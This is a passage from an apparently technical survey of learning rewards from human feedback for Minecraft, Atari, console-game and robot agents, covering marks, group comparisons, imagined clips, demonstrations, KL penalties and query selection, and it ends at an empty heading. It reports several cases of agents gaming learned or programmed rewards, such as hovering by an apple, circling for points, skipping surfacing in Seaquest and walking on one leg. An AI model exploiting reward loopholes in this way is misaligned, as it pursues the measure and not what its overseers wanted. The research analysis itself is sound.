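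Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than people could supervise live. The team therefore recreated the starting conditions of recorded episodes and replayed the instructor's words and movements while the agent acted freely. A replayed instructor cannot respond, so if the agent asks which cup the person wants, the recording just continues. The team also tried training a second agent to play the instructor. Agents that learned from it did as well with real people as those trained on replays, but worse on a set of difficult recorded scenarios.

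In a test task called "Position", the agent had to put one named object next to another. Behavioural cloning stopped improving on this task after about 700,000 updates, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. The resulting agent also outperformed a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters.

In live five-minute sessions, people gave the agent an average of 3.5 instructions or questions and judged whether it succeeded. It succeeded 89 per cent of the time. The Interactive Agents Team reports this as 92 per cent of the human rate in some parts of the paper and 93 per cent in others. These are the most relevant results because the instructions came from people and the tests did not depend on the reward model. Agents trained on programmed rewards for six tasks did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions people made up.

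Part of the success comes from how the team used the marks. They also trained a network to predict whether an annotator would make a positive mark, a negative mark or none at each step, and used its predictions directly as rewards. The resulting agent was better than the cloned one but significantly worse than the one trained on changes in utility.

The team also tested whether repeating the process helped. People asked the cloned agent to build various towers in 55,000 episodes, annotators marked the recordings, and the researchers trained a new agent. They then collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent and trained again. Each round improved the results, and the second agent scored higher than humans. This is encouraging for construction tasks in Minecraft, but the test covered only one type of task and two rounds.

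### What marks leave out

Annotators tend to mark what is easy to judge in the moment. In Minecraft, a player who digs away a bank of earth to make room for a house may seem to be wrecking the landscape. If annotators often mark such digging as a mistake, the agent may avoid it even when there is no other way to build the house. The Interactive Agents Team acknowledges this risk and notes that the method gives every mark equal weight. Longer recordings alone would not solve the problem, because with a discount factor of 0.96 per step, a reward 50 steps away counts for only 13 per cent of its value.

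Marks also give little information about quality. Adding 5 to U throughout one episode would leave every comparison within that episode unchanged, so the labels do not show whether it ended better than another episode. Annotators could use marks to teach an agent to find a ledge and pour water over it, but they would still need to compare finished waterfalls to teach it which of two is more beautiful.

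The method therefore suits tasks with visible steps towards a stated goal. This is consistent with the Playhouse results, where the gains were much larger for moving around and handling objects than for answering questions.

### Comparing groups of behaviours

When clips do share a goal, people can compare several at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that arranges clips by similarity in a circular chart. Annotators select two groups of clips, watch them side by side, remove or move any that do not belong, and say which group is closer to the behaviour they want. The program suggests groups to compare, but annotators can choose their own.

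The program turns each answer into ordinary preference labels. If one group has three clips and the other has five, it samples five pairs, using every clip at least once. An earlier method used all 15 possible pairs, but when the researchers tried this, training often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

They first tested the interface with synthetic annotators on six simulated tasks. Agents trained with it had normalised scores 69 per cent higher than agents trained with pairwise comparisons. However, 400 answers produced an average of 690 labels with the interface and 400 with pairs. With the same number of labels, the interface still had a higher average, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the program alone chose the groups, group comparisons did worse than pairs at equal label counts. The synthetic annotators that chose their own groups also had an advantage over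 real people, because they used the true scores to select a good range of behaviour.

Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning then used both methods to train Hopper, the one-legged robot, for 21 minutes each. They produced 87 per cent more labels with groups, and 10.8 per cent of those labels were wrong, compared with 12.8 per cent for pairs. Agents trained with groups scored 61 per cent higher on average, but with only ten participants this difference was not statistically significant either. Participants also found the group interface more mentally demanding.

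Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours per round. Their program groups robot clips by joint angles and positions. Minecraft clips would need a measure of similarity that reflects what the agent is doing, because an agent building a pen can look much like one tearing a pen down. With such a measure, the method would suit an expert who has little time and wants to see the range of an agent's behaviour before judging it.

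### Judging imagined behaviour

Pairs, groups and marks all rely on behaviour that has already happened. An agent early in training may do nothing worth preferring, and some mistakes are too serious to let a real robot make even once. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed showing people behaviour that never took place. Its method, ReQueST, uses a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what happens after each action.

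The program searches for sequences of actions whose imagined outcomes would be useful to judge. It looks for outcomes with a high or low predicted reward, outcomes on which several reward models disagree, and outcomes unlike those it has encountered before. A user then labels the imagined situations as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward models train on the labels.

Outcomes with a high predicted reward are useful because they can expose loopholes. If the reward model for a boat race gave a high reward for circling in a lagoon, the search could produce a video of a boat circling there, and the user could correct the reward before any agent learned to do it. But a search that goes too far from the recordings may produce images that make no sense, so the method has to balance informative examples against realistic ones. Reddy and colleagues tested it only in simple two-dimensional worlds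 with simulated users.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional arena. The agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge. Twenty people spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model. Annotators then spent ten hours drawing reward sketches, curves that rate how good each moment of a video is from −1 to 1. Sketching a 50-step clip took about 90 seconds.

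The first 500 sketches covered imagined clips of random actions. For the next 200, the program adjusted the actions to make the predicted reward as high or as low as possible. The finished agent planned its actions instead of using a policy learned by reinforcement learning. It predicted the outcomes of 128 random sequences of 100 actions, carried out the first 50 actions of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, and then planned again.

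On average, this agent ate two of the three apples, while an agent that moved at random ate one. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and all the falls during its training were mistakes by the people exploring the arena.

The type of feedback affected how well the agent learned. With the labels good, unsafe and neutral, the agent barely ate one apple, because only about ten of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. A sketch gives information even when the agent only approaches an apple. But an agent that follows the sketches gets the most predicted reward by walking up to an apple and staying there, which is another case of progress mistaken for reward. The researchers had to program a 100-point bonus for moments when the predicted reward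 was high and then suddenly fell, a sign that the agent had eaten the apple and it was gone.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) replaced the automatic search with a person who plays inside the world model. In a car-racing game, this person drove ten imagined 30-second episodes, deliberately including mistakes. This took five minutes, whereas ReQueST needed more than three minutes of computing for every 50-step clip. The driver's clips were also more varied and led to higher average scores, although the evidence for the higher scores was weak (p = 0.06).

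The researchers then compared types of feedback by how long a person spent giving it.

| Source of clips | Feedback | Seconds per answer | Answers for the best model | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic search (ReQueST) | Good, unsafe or neutral | 1.7 | 3,675 | 102 |
| Person driving | Good, unsafe or neutral | 1.7 | 2,205 | 61 |
| Person driving | Preference between two clips | 7.1 | 500 | 59 |
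| Person driving | Preference, with "equal" allowed | 7.4 | 500 | 62 |
| Person driving | Preference and a safety judgment | 7.9 | 500 | 66 |

Giving a preference took about four times as long as giving a simple label, but after 20 minutes of feedback the agents trained on preferences were already considerably better.

Imagined behaviour is most useful where real mistakes would cause serious damage. Rahtz and colleagues point out that the method needs enough safe recordings and people who can recognise danger. It also works best when danger builds up gradually rather than all at once, as when a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor opens its hand. Errors in the world model can also make clips hard to judge. When two annotators reviewed the same 600 pairs of imagined driving clips, both skipped 172 of them, partly because of visual errors.

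In Minecraft, an agent that falls off a cliff only loses time, so safety is a weaker reason to imagine behaviour. Researchers could still borrow the idea of having a person produce the clips, in this case by playing the game. In a few minutes, a player could make good waterfalls, dull ones and some that exploit likely loopholes, which would give annotators useful comparisons before the agent can make a waterfall at all.

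### Asking for reasons

A preference label does not record why someone chose a clip. An annotator may prefer one robot's route because it is shorter or because it stays further from obstacles.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, annotators added tags such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness" to their choices in 350 comparisons. The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the tags. The researchers added its output, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, to a programmed reward for reaching the goal. They also tested regularisation that penalises large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next. Three judges then compared the robots' routes without knowing which method had produced them.

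| Training of the reward model | Success at weight 0.1 | Success at weight 0.2 | Judges' preference rate at 0.1 | Judges' preference rate at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 67% | 65% | 33% | 23% |
| With reasons | 73% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| With regularisation | 75% | 82% | 68% | 82% |
| With both | 78% | 73% | 67% | 80% |

Reason tags helped, but regularisation alone did better on all four measures and required no extra work from annotators. Adding the tags to regularisation improved only one of the four. The tags may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the reward model from overfitting the small dataset, rather than by adding information about what people wanted.

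Kazantzidis and colleagues instead use reasons to make some preferences count more than others. Annotators first say whether each driving clip is safe, and choose between the clips only if both are. If just one clip is safe, it gets a label of 1, the strongest possible preference. If both are safe, the preferred clip gets 0.75. If both are unsafe, they count as equal.

The effect follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. With a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the predicted chance of preferring the clip is also 0.75, which corresponds to a difference in total reward of ln 3, or about 1.1. With a label of 1, a larger difference always lowers the loss. The reward model therefore learns larger differences for safety than for speed.

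In the experiments, the car slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone, but this safer driving came with a lower score than that of the car trained with "equal" answers. Performance dropped only slightly when the researchers randomly changed 60 per cent of the answers comparing two safe clips, but it collapsed when more than 15 per cent of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

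In a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, annotators named the most serious problem they saw. The researchers could then change the car's priorities by adjusting the label for each problem. In tests with potholes but no other cars, lowering the label for potholes from 1 to 0.95 produced a car that almost never left the road but hit more potholes. The effects of these adjustments were less predictable when one problem caused another. After the researchers lowered the label for collisions, the car also hit more potholes, because other cars pushed it into them.

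This format could suit the BASALT building tasks, whose rules forbid harming the village. Annotators could first say whether the agent had damaged a farm or attacked a villager, and compare the houses only if it had not. They would need to see the whole episode to answer the first question.

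## Starting from demonstrations and pretrained players

An annotator can teach an agent only about behaviour that appears in the clips. An untrained Minecraft agent presses keys at random, so its clips show it spinning, hopping and hitting the ground. Getting even one log takes 60 attacks in a row, which last three seconds and would not fit in a two-second clip.

Suppose an annotator compares 500 pairs of these clips, and no clip shows a log, let alone a waterfall. If the annotator calls the pairs equal, the reward model learns to give every clip about the same total reward, and the policy has nothing to optimize. If the annotator picks winners anyway, perhaps because one agent was facing a tree, the labels are mostly noise. In both cases the policy learns little that is useful, so the next batch of clips looks much like the first.

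Even a correct reward function would not solve this problem. Baker and colleagues gave an untrained network their programmed rewards for obtaining the items leading to a diamond pickaxe. It occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves, but it never learned to collect logs reliably.

Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparisons also convey information slowly. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so a person provides only a few hundred bits an hour. A demonstration helps with both problems because it contains good behaviour from the start and records a decision at every step.

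### Imitation first, then comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues combined the two kinds of feedback in this order:

1. An expert game tester plays three to nine episodes of a game.
2. The policy learns to imitate the recordings.
3. The policy plays the game, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from its play.
4. The reward model trains on these labels.
5. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, now with rewards from the reward model.
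6. The policy plays for 100,000 steps while learning from the reward model. The annotator then labels new pairs, and the reward model trains on all the labels so far. This step repeats 500 times.

The policy here is a network that estimates the value Q(o, a) of taking action a after observation o, and it usually takes the action with the highest value. Part of its training needs a reward for every time step, but during step 2 the reward model is still untrained and outputs small random numbers. The policy therefore trains on the demonstrations again in step 5.

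The imitation part of the training does not need rewards. For each demonstrated step, it has the loss

loss = maxₐ [Q(o, a) + m(a)] − Q(o, expert's action),

where m(a) is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action. If the network gives the expert's action a value of 2.0 and the best alternative 1.5, the loss is 1.5 + 1 − 2.0 = 0.5. Training reduces it to zero by widening the gap between the two values to 1.

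The demonstrations stay in the agent's memory throughout, so the agent keeps imitating them while it learns from the reward model. This holds the agent back if the expert plays badly. When the researchers gradually removed the imitation loss, the agent improved at Enduro, where the expert was poor, but got worse at Montezuma's Revenge, where it depended on the demonstrations.

### Results on nine Atari games

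Ibarz and colleagues tested the method on six of the games from the 2017 experiments and on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, three games where agents rarely find rewards by chance. They used 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels per run, and a synthetic annotator supplied most of them.

With preferences alone, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Hero, more labels did not help unless the agent also had demonstrations. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, made a significant difference.

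About 1,000 comparisons were also enough for the combined method to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, or in six if we count only games where every variant of the method won. The clear exception was Private Eye, where ordinary preference labels made performance much worse.

The table gives scores for agents that learned from demonstrations, 6,800 synthetic labels and extra labels that a program generated from the demonstrations. The last column is for agents that learned from the same demonstrations and the game's own score.

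| Game | Demonstrator's average | Agent with learned reward | Agent with game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

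The learned reward did well given that the labels covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's steps. In most games, though, the agent performed far worse than the demonstrator. Ibarz and colleagues count its play as superhuman only in Pong and Enduro. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to come up for air. The researchers had removed the ends of episodes, so running out of air brought only a small penalty, which the agent could make up for by spending more time shooting enemies.

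Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The researchers estimate that people label 750 pairs an hour, so 6,800 labels take about nine hours. The demonstrations for each game contain 12 to 84 minutes of play. In Montezuma's Revenge, 20 minutes of play made progress possible, after about nine hours' worth of comparisons alone had produced none.

Human labels worked about as well as synthetic ones in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Their attempts to encourage exploration also trapped some agents in repetitive behaviour. The main results therefore show how much demonstrations help when the labels match the score, an easier setting than learning from people.

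### Labels that always prefer the demonstration

Demonstrations can also provide preference labels without an annotator. Ibarz and colleagues paired each agent clip in the first batch with a random demonstration clip and automatically labelled the demonstration as better. The 500 initial pairs contained 1,000 agent clips, so this added 1,000 labels. The added labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Breakout they made the agent worse, because the expert never used the strong strategy of tunnelling through the wall and bouncing the ball around behind it.

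The 2021 BASALT team NotYourRL trained its reward model entirely on automatic labels. Its program ranked human clips above agent clips, agent clips above clips of a random policy, and clips from late in an episode above earlier ones. The last rule depends on most of the reward coming towards the end. In all four Minecraft tasks, the reward model predicted the preferred clip with more than 80 per cent accuracy. But according to Shah and colleagues, the reward did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour. The team left the reward model out of its entry and submitted a policy trained by imitation.

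The team suspected that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. For example, suppose people turn the camera smoothly and the agent jerks it around. A reward model could give 0.1 points for every step with smooth camera movement. Over a 25-step clip, the person's total would be 2.5 points higher, and the Bradley-Terry formula would give the human clip a 92 per cent chance of being preferred. The size of the loss gradient with respect to each clip's total would fall from 0.5 to 0.08, so further training would teach the model little about waterfalls. An agent trained on this reward would learn to turn the camera smoothly.

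Only about 1.5 per cent of random 25-step clips from an average waterfall demonstration show the player pouring the water. In nearly all comparisons using the other clips, the reward model learns little except to score a person's walking and climbing above the agent's.

The labels also never rank one finished waterfall above another. If two people make waterfalls, one beautiful and one dull, both count as better than the agent's clips. The labels rank two clips of the agent only by when they happened, even if the agent wandered aimlessly throughout. To improve, the agent needs to know which of its own attempts is better, but a reward model can distinguish people from agents very accurately without learning this.

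Differences between recordings can be even more trivial. Ibarz and colleagues accidentally hid the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations and in the agent's own frames, and the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. This error affected the policy, but a reward model trained to separate the two sources could learn to use the same difference. Automatic labels were less risky in their experiments because they made up only about 13 per cent of the total, and the rest compared the agent's clips with each other.

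Automatic labels are more promising when acting like a person is almost the same as doing the task. In *DIP-RL*, Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023) tested them on chopping trees in Minecraft. They collected 25 demonstrations, always started the agent at the same place in the same world, and disabled the buttons it did not need. A program labelled the demonstration as preferred in every comparison. People demonstrating this task spend much of their time walking up to trees and hitting them, so an agent that acts like them is largely doing the task.

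In its best episode, the agent collected four logs, which was the maximum and matched the human players. On average it collected about two and a half times as many as an agent trained on the game's reward for logs. But SQIL, an imitation method, collected 13.8 per cent more than DIP-RL. SQIL gives every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every step by the agent 0. Learning a reward from the comparisons brought no clear advantage over this fixed rule. Novoseller and colleagues suggest that the changing reward may have made training unstable. They trained each method only once, in a single world, so the difference could also be due to chance.

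### Learning to play from online videos

Twenty-five recordings can teach an agent to chop a particular tree, but a Minecraft player needs many other skills. People have uploaded an enormous number of Minecraft videos, but ordinary videos don't record which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues worked around this in three steps.

The researchers first paid people to play while software recorded their actions. They trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next. For example, if the inventory is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player must have pressed the inventory key. The network identified 90.6 per cent of key presses correctly. The researchers then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video with actions, and trained a policy on the labelled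 videos by behavioural cloning.

The resulting player can chop trees, swim, hunt animals and climb by jumping and placing blocks under itself. It is still much weaker than the people it imitates. In an hour of play it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. It also can't be given a goal. It is useful for preference learning because it supplies clips in which something happens.

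BASALT provides some evidence of this. In 2022, the organisers gave all entrants this pretrained player. In *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report that every agent could now move around the world. Judges called 28 to 44 per cent of comparisons a draw, depending on the task, down from 80 per cent the year before. The organisers had also changed how they recruited judges, so better agents may not account for the whole difference.

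The starting point also limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. In the diamond pickaxe experiments, the player pretrained on all the videos earned about 13 points and learned to make a furnace but never learned to smelt iron. When Baker and colleagues fine-tuned the player on videos of people starting a new game before applying reinforcement learning, it earned about 25 points and made iron pickaxes in more than 80 per cent of its episodes.

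### The penalty for drifting from the starting policy

Reinforcement learning can destroy the skills that made the pretrained player useful, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Early in the pickaxe task, the agent earns rewards for chopping wood but none for using a furnace, because it has no iron ore yet. Training that makes chopping more likely can also make the agent forget how to use a furnace before it finds any ore.

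To prevent it, Baker and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the starting policy, π₀, and added a penalty when the new policy, π, moved away from it:

penalty = ρ × Σₐ π₀(a | o) ln [π₀(a | o) / π(a | o)].

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and ρ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose that in a given situation the starting policy opens a furnace 5 per cent of the time. If the new policy does so 4 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.001. If the figure falls to 0.1 per cent, the divergence is 0.15, more than 100 times as large. The penalty is therefore tiny for small changes but much larger when the new policy abandons something the pretrained player sometimes did.

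Baker and colleagues found that a high penalty weight stopped the agent from pursuing the reward, while a low one did not protect its skills. They started the weight at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training, so the agent could depart further from human play once it had learned which skills were valuable. Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent made nothing more advanced than a crafting table.

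A learned reward is another reason to keep the agent close to its starting policy. The reward model has labels only for the kinds of behaviour that annotators have seen, so it becomes less reliable as the agent moves away from them. The penalty slows this movement, but it also preserves bad habits. If a cloned policy walks up to natural waterfalls instead of making its own, a strong penalty encourages it to keep doing so.

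*FDPP* (2025) shows the same trade-off in robot control. It trained reward models on 1,024 human comparisons each and used them to adjust pretrained policies. A policy barely changed when the KL weight was large, and followed the learned reward more closely when the weight was smaller.

### Three stages in a console game

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applies the usual method for training chatbots to Bleeding Edge, a console game in which two teams of four fight each other. Each match starts on a small island with three jumppads, which launch players towards different parts of the main island. Human players use all three. The researchers wanted an agent that always used the jumppad they chose, which takes about ten seconds to reach by a direct route.

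| Stage | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating general play | 9,875 hours of recordings | Reached any jumppad in 56% of episodes |
| Imitating selected play | 300 successful runs, 100 for each jumppad | Reached any jumppad in 89% |
| Learning from preferences | A reward model, followed by 9,600 episodes of practice | Reached the chosen jumppad in nearly 100% |

An agent acting at random never reached a jumppad. Agents trained only on the 300 selected runs failed about twice as often as those that had first learned from general play, and had trouble recovering from mistakes. If they missed a jumppad and hit the wall behind it, they kept running into the wall, whereas the pretrained agents could turn round and try again. None of the 300 runs contained that correction, so the pretrained agents must have learned it from the larger dataset of general play.

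A program supplied the preferences by ranking runs to the chosen jumppad first, runs to another jumppad second and failures last, with shorter runs ahead of longer ones. The reward model used the agent's own network to process the images. When trained on about 100 comparisons, it ranked more than 90 per cent of new pairs correctly. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in under an hour.

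The pretrained network seems to have helped the reward model avoid shortcuts. When the researchers tried a reward model that processed images with random, untrained weights, its accuracy for the right-hand jumppad fell to about 20 per cent as it received more comparisons. They think the model had learned to prefer short runs from one starting point, where 84 per cent of the successful runs to that jumppad began.

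The right-hand jumppad was also harder for the agent. After a day of practice it reached the left one consistently but the right one only about 40 per cent of the time. Half the episodes began on the right-hand side of the island, but the fine-tuned agent almost never reached that jumppad from there, so it had few successes to learn from. Imitating selected play had made the agent more reliable but less varied. An agent that skipped this stage learned the two directions more evenly, although it was slower and less successful overall.

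The researchers solved the problem by adding another round of imitation before the reinforcement learning. They used the reward model to pick the best 20 per cent of the agent's recorded runs and trained the agent to copy them. This made the rare successes more common, and the agent then mastered the right-hand jumppad in the same amount of practice.

The researchers didn't need a KL penalty, probably because they changed only the final part of the network and left its general skills alone. The results are good evidence that the stages work together in a modern 3D game, but weaker evidence about tasks without a programmable reward, since a few lines of code can check which jumppad the agent reached.

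### Preference learning in BASALT 2022

Two teams in the 2022 BASALT competition tried to combine the pretrained Minecraft player with human preferences on tasks that lack such a reward. One team, KAIROS, developed Preference-Based IQ-Learning. It builds on IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns the value of actions from demonstrations. While the agent trained, people compared videos of its attempts, and a reward model attached to the pretrained network learned from their choices. The agent's value estimates then had to both favour the demonstrators' actions and predict high totals of the learned reward.

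KAIROS also penalised the policy for failing to match the demonstrations and for changing too much from one training round to the next. The second penalty differs from the one in the pickaxe experiments, which measured the distance from a fixed starting policy. A limit on each round slows drift, but the policy can still move far from its starting point over many rounds.

KABasalt planned a more standard sequence of imitation, then reward modelling from preferences, then reinforcement learning. Milani and colleagues say its main contribution was making the pretrained player work with existing imitation and reinforcement learning software, which had incompatible interfaces.

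Both teams won research prizes, but on average their agents scored slightly below the organisers' baseline, which used only behavioural cloning. This is a poor result for preference learning, but not a decisive one, because the rules allowed only four days of computing on one graphics card and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks together. The pickaxe agent, by comparison, trained for 1.3 million episodes on a single task with a programmed reward.

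*Human-Guided Phasic Policy Gradient in Minecraft* similarly fine-tunes a pretrained player with a reward model learned from human preferences. It uses the same family of reinforcement learning algorithms as the pickaxe experiments and reports significant improvements on complex tasks.

### Game agents since 2025

Pretraining has since expanded beyond single games. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a player trained to imitate 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. After further training on games it had not seen before, the player succeeded up to 52 per cent more often than models trained from scratch.

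Some recent agents follow imitation with reinforcement learning that does not use human preferences. In *Apprentice* (2026), an agent first imitates hand-written programs that play each game using the game's internal state. The same programs then evaluate the agent's actions in situations it reaches by itself. *Player-1* (2026) starts with supervised training and continues with reinforcement learning in synthetic games. These approaches suit games in which a program can identify good play, but they do not provide a way to judge results such as whether a waterfall is beautiful.

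*Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) still used preferences but changed much less of the agent. The researchers worked with two pretrained Minecraft players, GROOT and STEVE-1, which take a goal as part of their input and represent it inside the network as a list of numbers. They collected a few hundred attempts at a task, picked out the best and worst, and adjusted only those numbers to make the good attempts more likely and the bad ones less likely. The rest of the network stayed frozen, so it could not forget its skills, and the method needed no separate reward model. People can pick out the best and worst attempts, but most of the experiments used the game's rewards instead.

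Across 17 tasks, performance improved by an average of 72.0 per cent for GROOT and 81.6 per cent for STEVE-1. These averages give a lot of weight to tasks the players could barely do. GROOT's success rate on one task rose from 1.2 to 7.4 per cent, which accounts for 30 of the 72 percentage points in its average improvement.

The bad attempts were important too. On one task, adjusting the goal to imitate only the good attempts reduced GROOT's success rate from 42.0 to 18.2 per cent, while using both good and bad attempts raised it to 57.2 per cent. The method still depends on the pretrained player succeeding occasionally. On two of the 17 tasks, STEVE-1 never succeeded before or after tuning.

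## Getting more from each human judgment

An agent that starts from demonstrations or a pretrained player still needs people to compare its attempts, and people answer slowly. Researchers therefore try to improve feedback efficiency, meaning how good the agent's behaviour becomes for a given amount of human judging time. They do this by choosing questions more carefully or by learning more from each answer.

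### How much an annotator can convey in an hour

A choice between two clips conveys a full bit of information only if the reward model could not have predicted it. If one clip has a probability p of winning, the average information in the answer is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

A comparison conveys 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, but only 0.29 bits when one answer is 95 per cent likely. Mistakes reduce this further. Ibarz and colleagues found that their annotators mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of clip pairs. If one answer in ten is wrong, even a comparison with equally likely answers conveys only 0.53 bits, so 750 answers an hour convey at most about 400 bits.

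The 6,800 labels in the largest experiments by Christiano and colleagues take 7.6 hours at four seconds each. Each label compares two 25-step clips, so the clips contain 340,000 steps in total, or about 0.7 per cent of the 50 million steps the agent played. This amount of labelling is practical for Atari. Christiano and colleagues argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because the computing already cost about as much as the annotators.

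The figures look much worse for the house-building task, which has a 12-minute limit. Christiano and colleagues found that judging time grows roughly in proportion to clip length, except for very short clips, where people mostly need time to understand the situation. The table's figures are based on the assumption that an annotator watches the longer recordings one after the other at normal speed.

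| What the annotator compares | Time per answer | Answers in 7.6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of 1 to 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 6,800 |
| Clips of 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 680 |
| Full 12-minute recordings | 24 minutes | 19 |

Nineteen answers convey at most 19 bits, which is very little for teaching an agent what a good house looks like. Watching at eight times the speed would raise the limit to about 150 bits. Short clips allow many more answers, but the 340,000 steps they cover add up to only 24 full-length episodes. If the agent practised as much as the diamond pickaxe agent did, the labelled clips would cover about 0.002 per cent of its steps.

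### Asking about uncertain pairs

A predictable answer adds little information, so one remedy is to ask about pairs whose winner the reward model cannot predict. Christiano and colleagues' program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed. Three reward models each predicted the winner of every pair, and the program showed annotators the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

Disagreement between models is more useful than uncertainty alone. Suppose the three models predict a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance that a person will prefer the first clip. The person's answer then helps to decide between the models. If all three predict 50 per cent, perhaps because both clips show the agent standing still, the answer does not favour any of them. The information an answer is expected to give about the reward is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual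 predictions. This is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits in the first case and 1 − 1 = 0 bits in the second.

Choosing pairs this way has had mixed results in practice. Christiano and colleagues found that it made some agents worse. Ibarz and colleagues found that it was no better than random choice in Atari and slowed updates to the reward model. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found that asking about uncertain pairs helped a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk but brought no extra gain on two simpler robots.

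*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-learning methods, again found that choosing uncertain pairs helped on the four-legged robot. Choosing pairs to cover the full range of recorded behaviour was slower and no better than random choice. The uncertain pairs produced more "equal" answers than the others, yet they led to better walking. Evidently, a tie can be informative when the reward models had predicted a winner.

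Pairs of clips that the reward models are uncertain about may also be hard for people to judge. *SENIOR* (2025) therefore selects clips with clearly different movements, and steers the agent's exploration towards behaviour that people prefer. Its tests covered six simulated and four real-world robot tasks. *PB²* (2025) trains a population of policies so that the clips differ more. In its navigation tests, a synthetic annotator answered only 4 to 20 questions and chose at random when the two clips' scores were close.

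Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use statistical experimental design to choose comparisons in batches, so several annotators can work at once. With few comparisons, their method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. It also has mathematical guarantees that choosing comparisons by model disagreement lacks.

### Exploring before the first question

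Careful selection cannot help much if every clip shows random movement. PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a question. During this phase, the reward for reaching a state s is

r = ln (distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour),

where the neighbours are states the agent has already visited. An unfamiliar posture at a distance of 2 earns 0.69 points, while a familiar one at a distance of 0.5 loses 0.69. The robot learns to adopt many different postures, so the first clips give annotators something to compare.

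PEBBLE also stores the agent's experience and trains on it repeatedly. It recalculates every stored reward whenever the reward model changes, much as Ibarz and colleagues did in Atari, so that the policy does not keep learning from outdated rewards. Reusing experience indirectly reduces the number of labels needed, because annotators answer questions in rounds while the agent practises, and an agent that learns from fewer steps needs fewer rounds.

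With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE matched agents trained on the true score in three walking and running tasks. The researchers also updated the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm, but even with up to 2,100 labels it fell short of the same algorithm trained on the true score. On the four-legged robot, recalculating rewards improved PEBBLE's performance substantially, and the exploration phase improved it further. In the B-Pref experiments, both methods used the exploration phase and chose pairs the same way, and PEBBLE still did better in most tasks. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from reusing experience.

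Lee and colleagues also answered questions themselves. They taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in the 2017 project, and taught the four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. Another 200 taught a two-legged robot to walk naturally, whereas an agent trained on the benchmark's programmed reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg. These results are encouraging, but the backflip figures do not establish an 18-fold saving, because the same people gave the labels and judged the results, and the two projects used different learning algorithms.

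The exploration reward may not transfer well to Minecraft. In the robot experiments, a state consisted mainly of joint positions and speeds. A Minecraft agent receives a picture, and turning the camera changes almost every pixel, so the same reward could lead it to just look around. An agent pretrained on human videos also produces varied clips without this reward.

### Automatic labels for easy pairs

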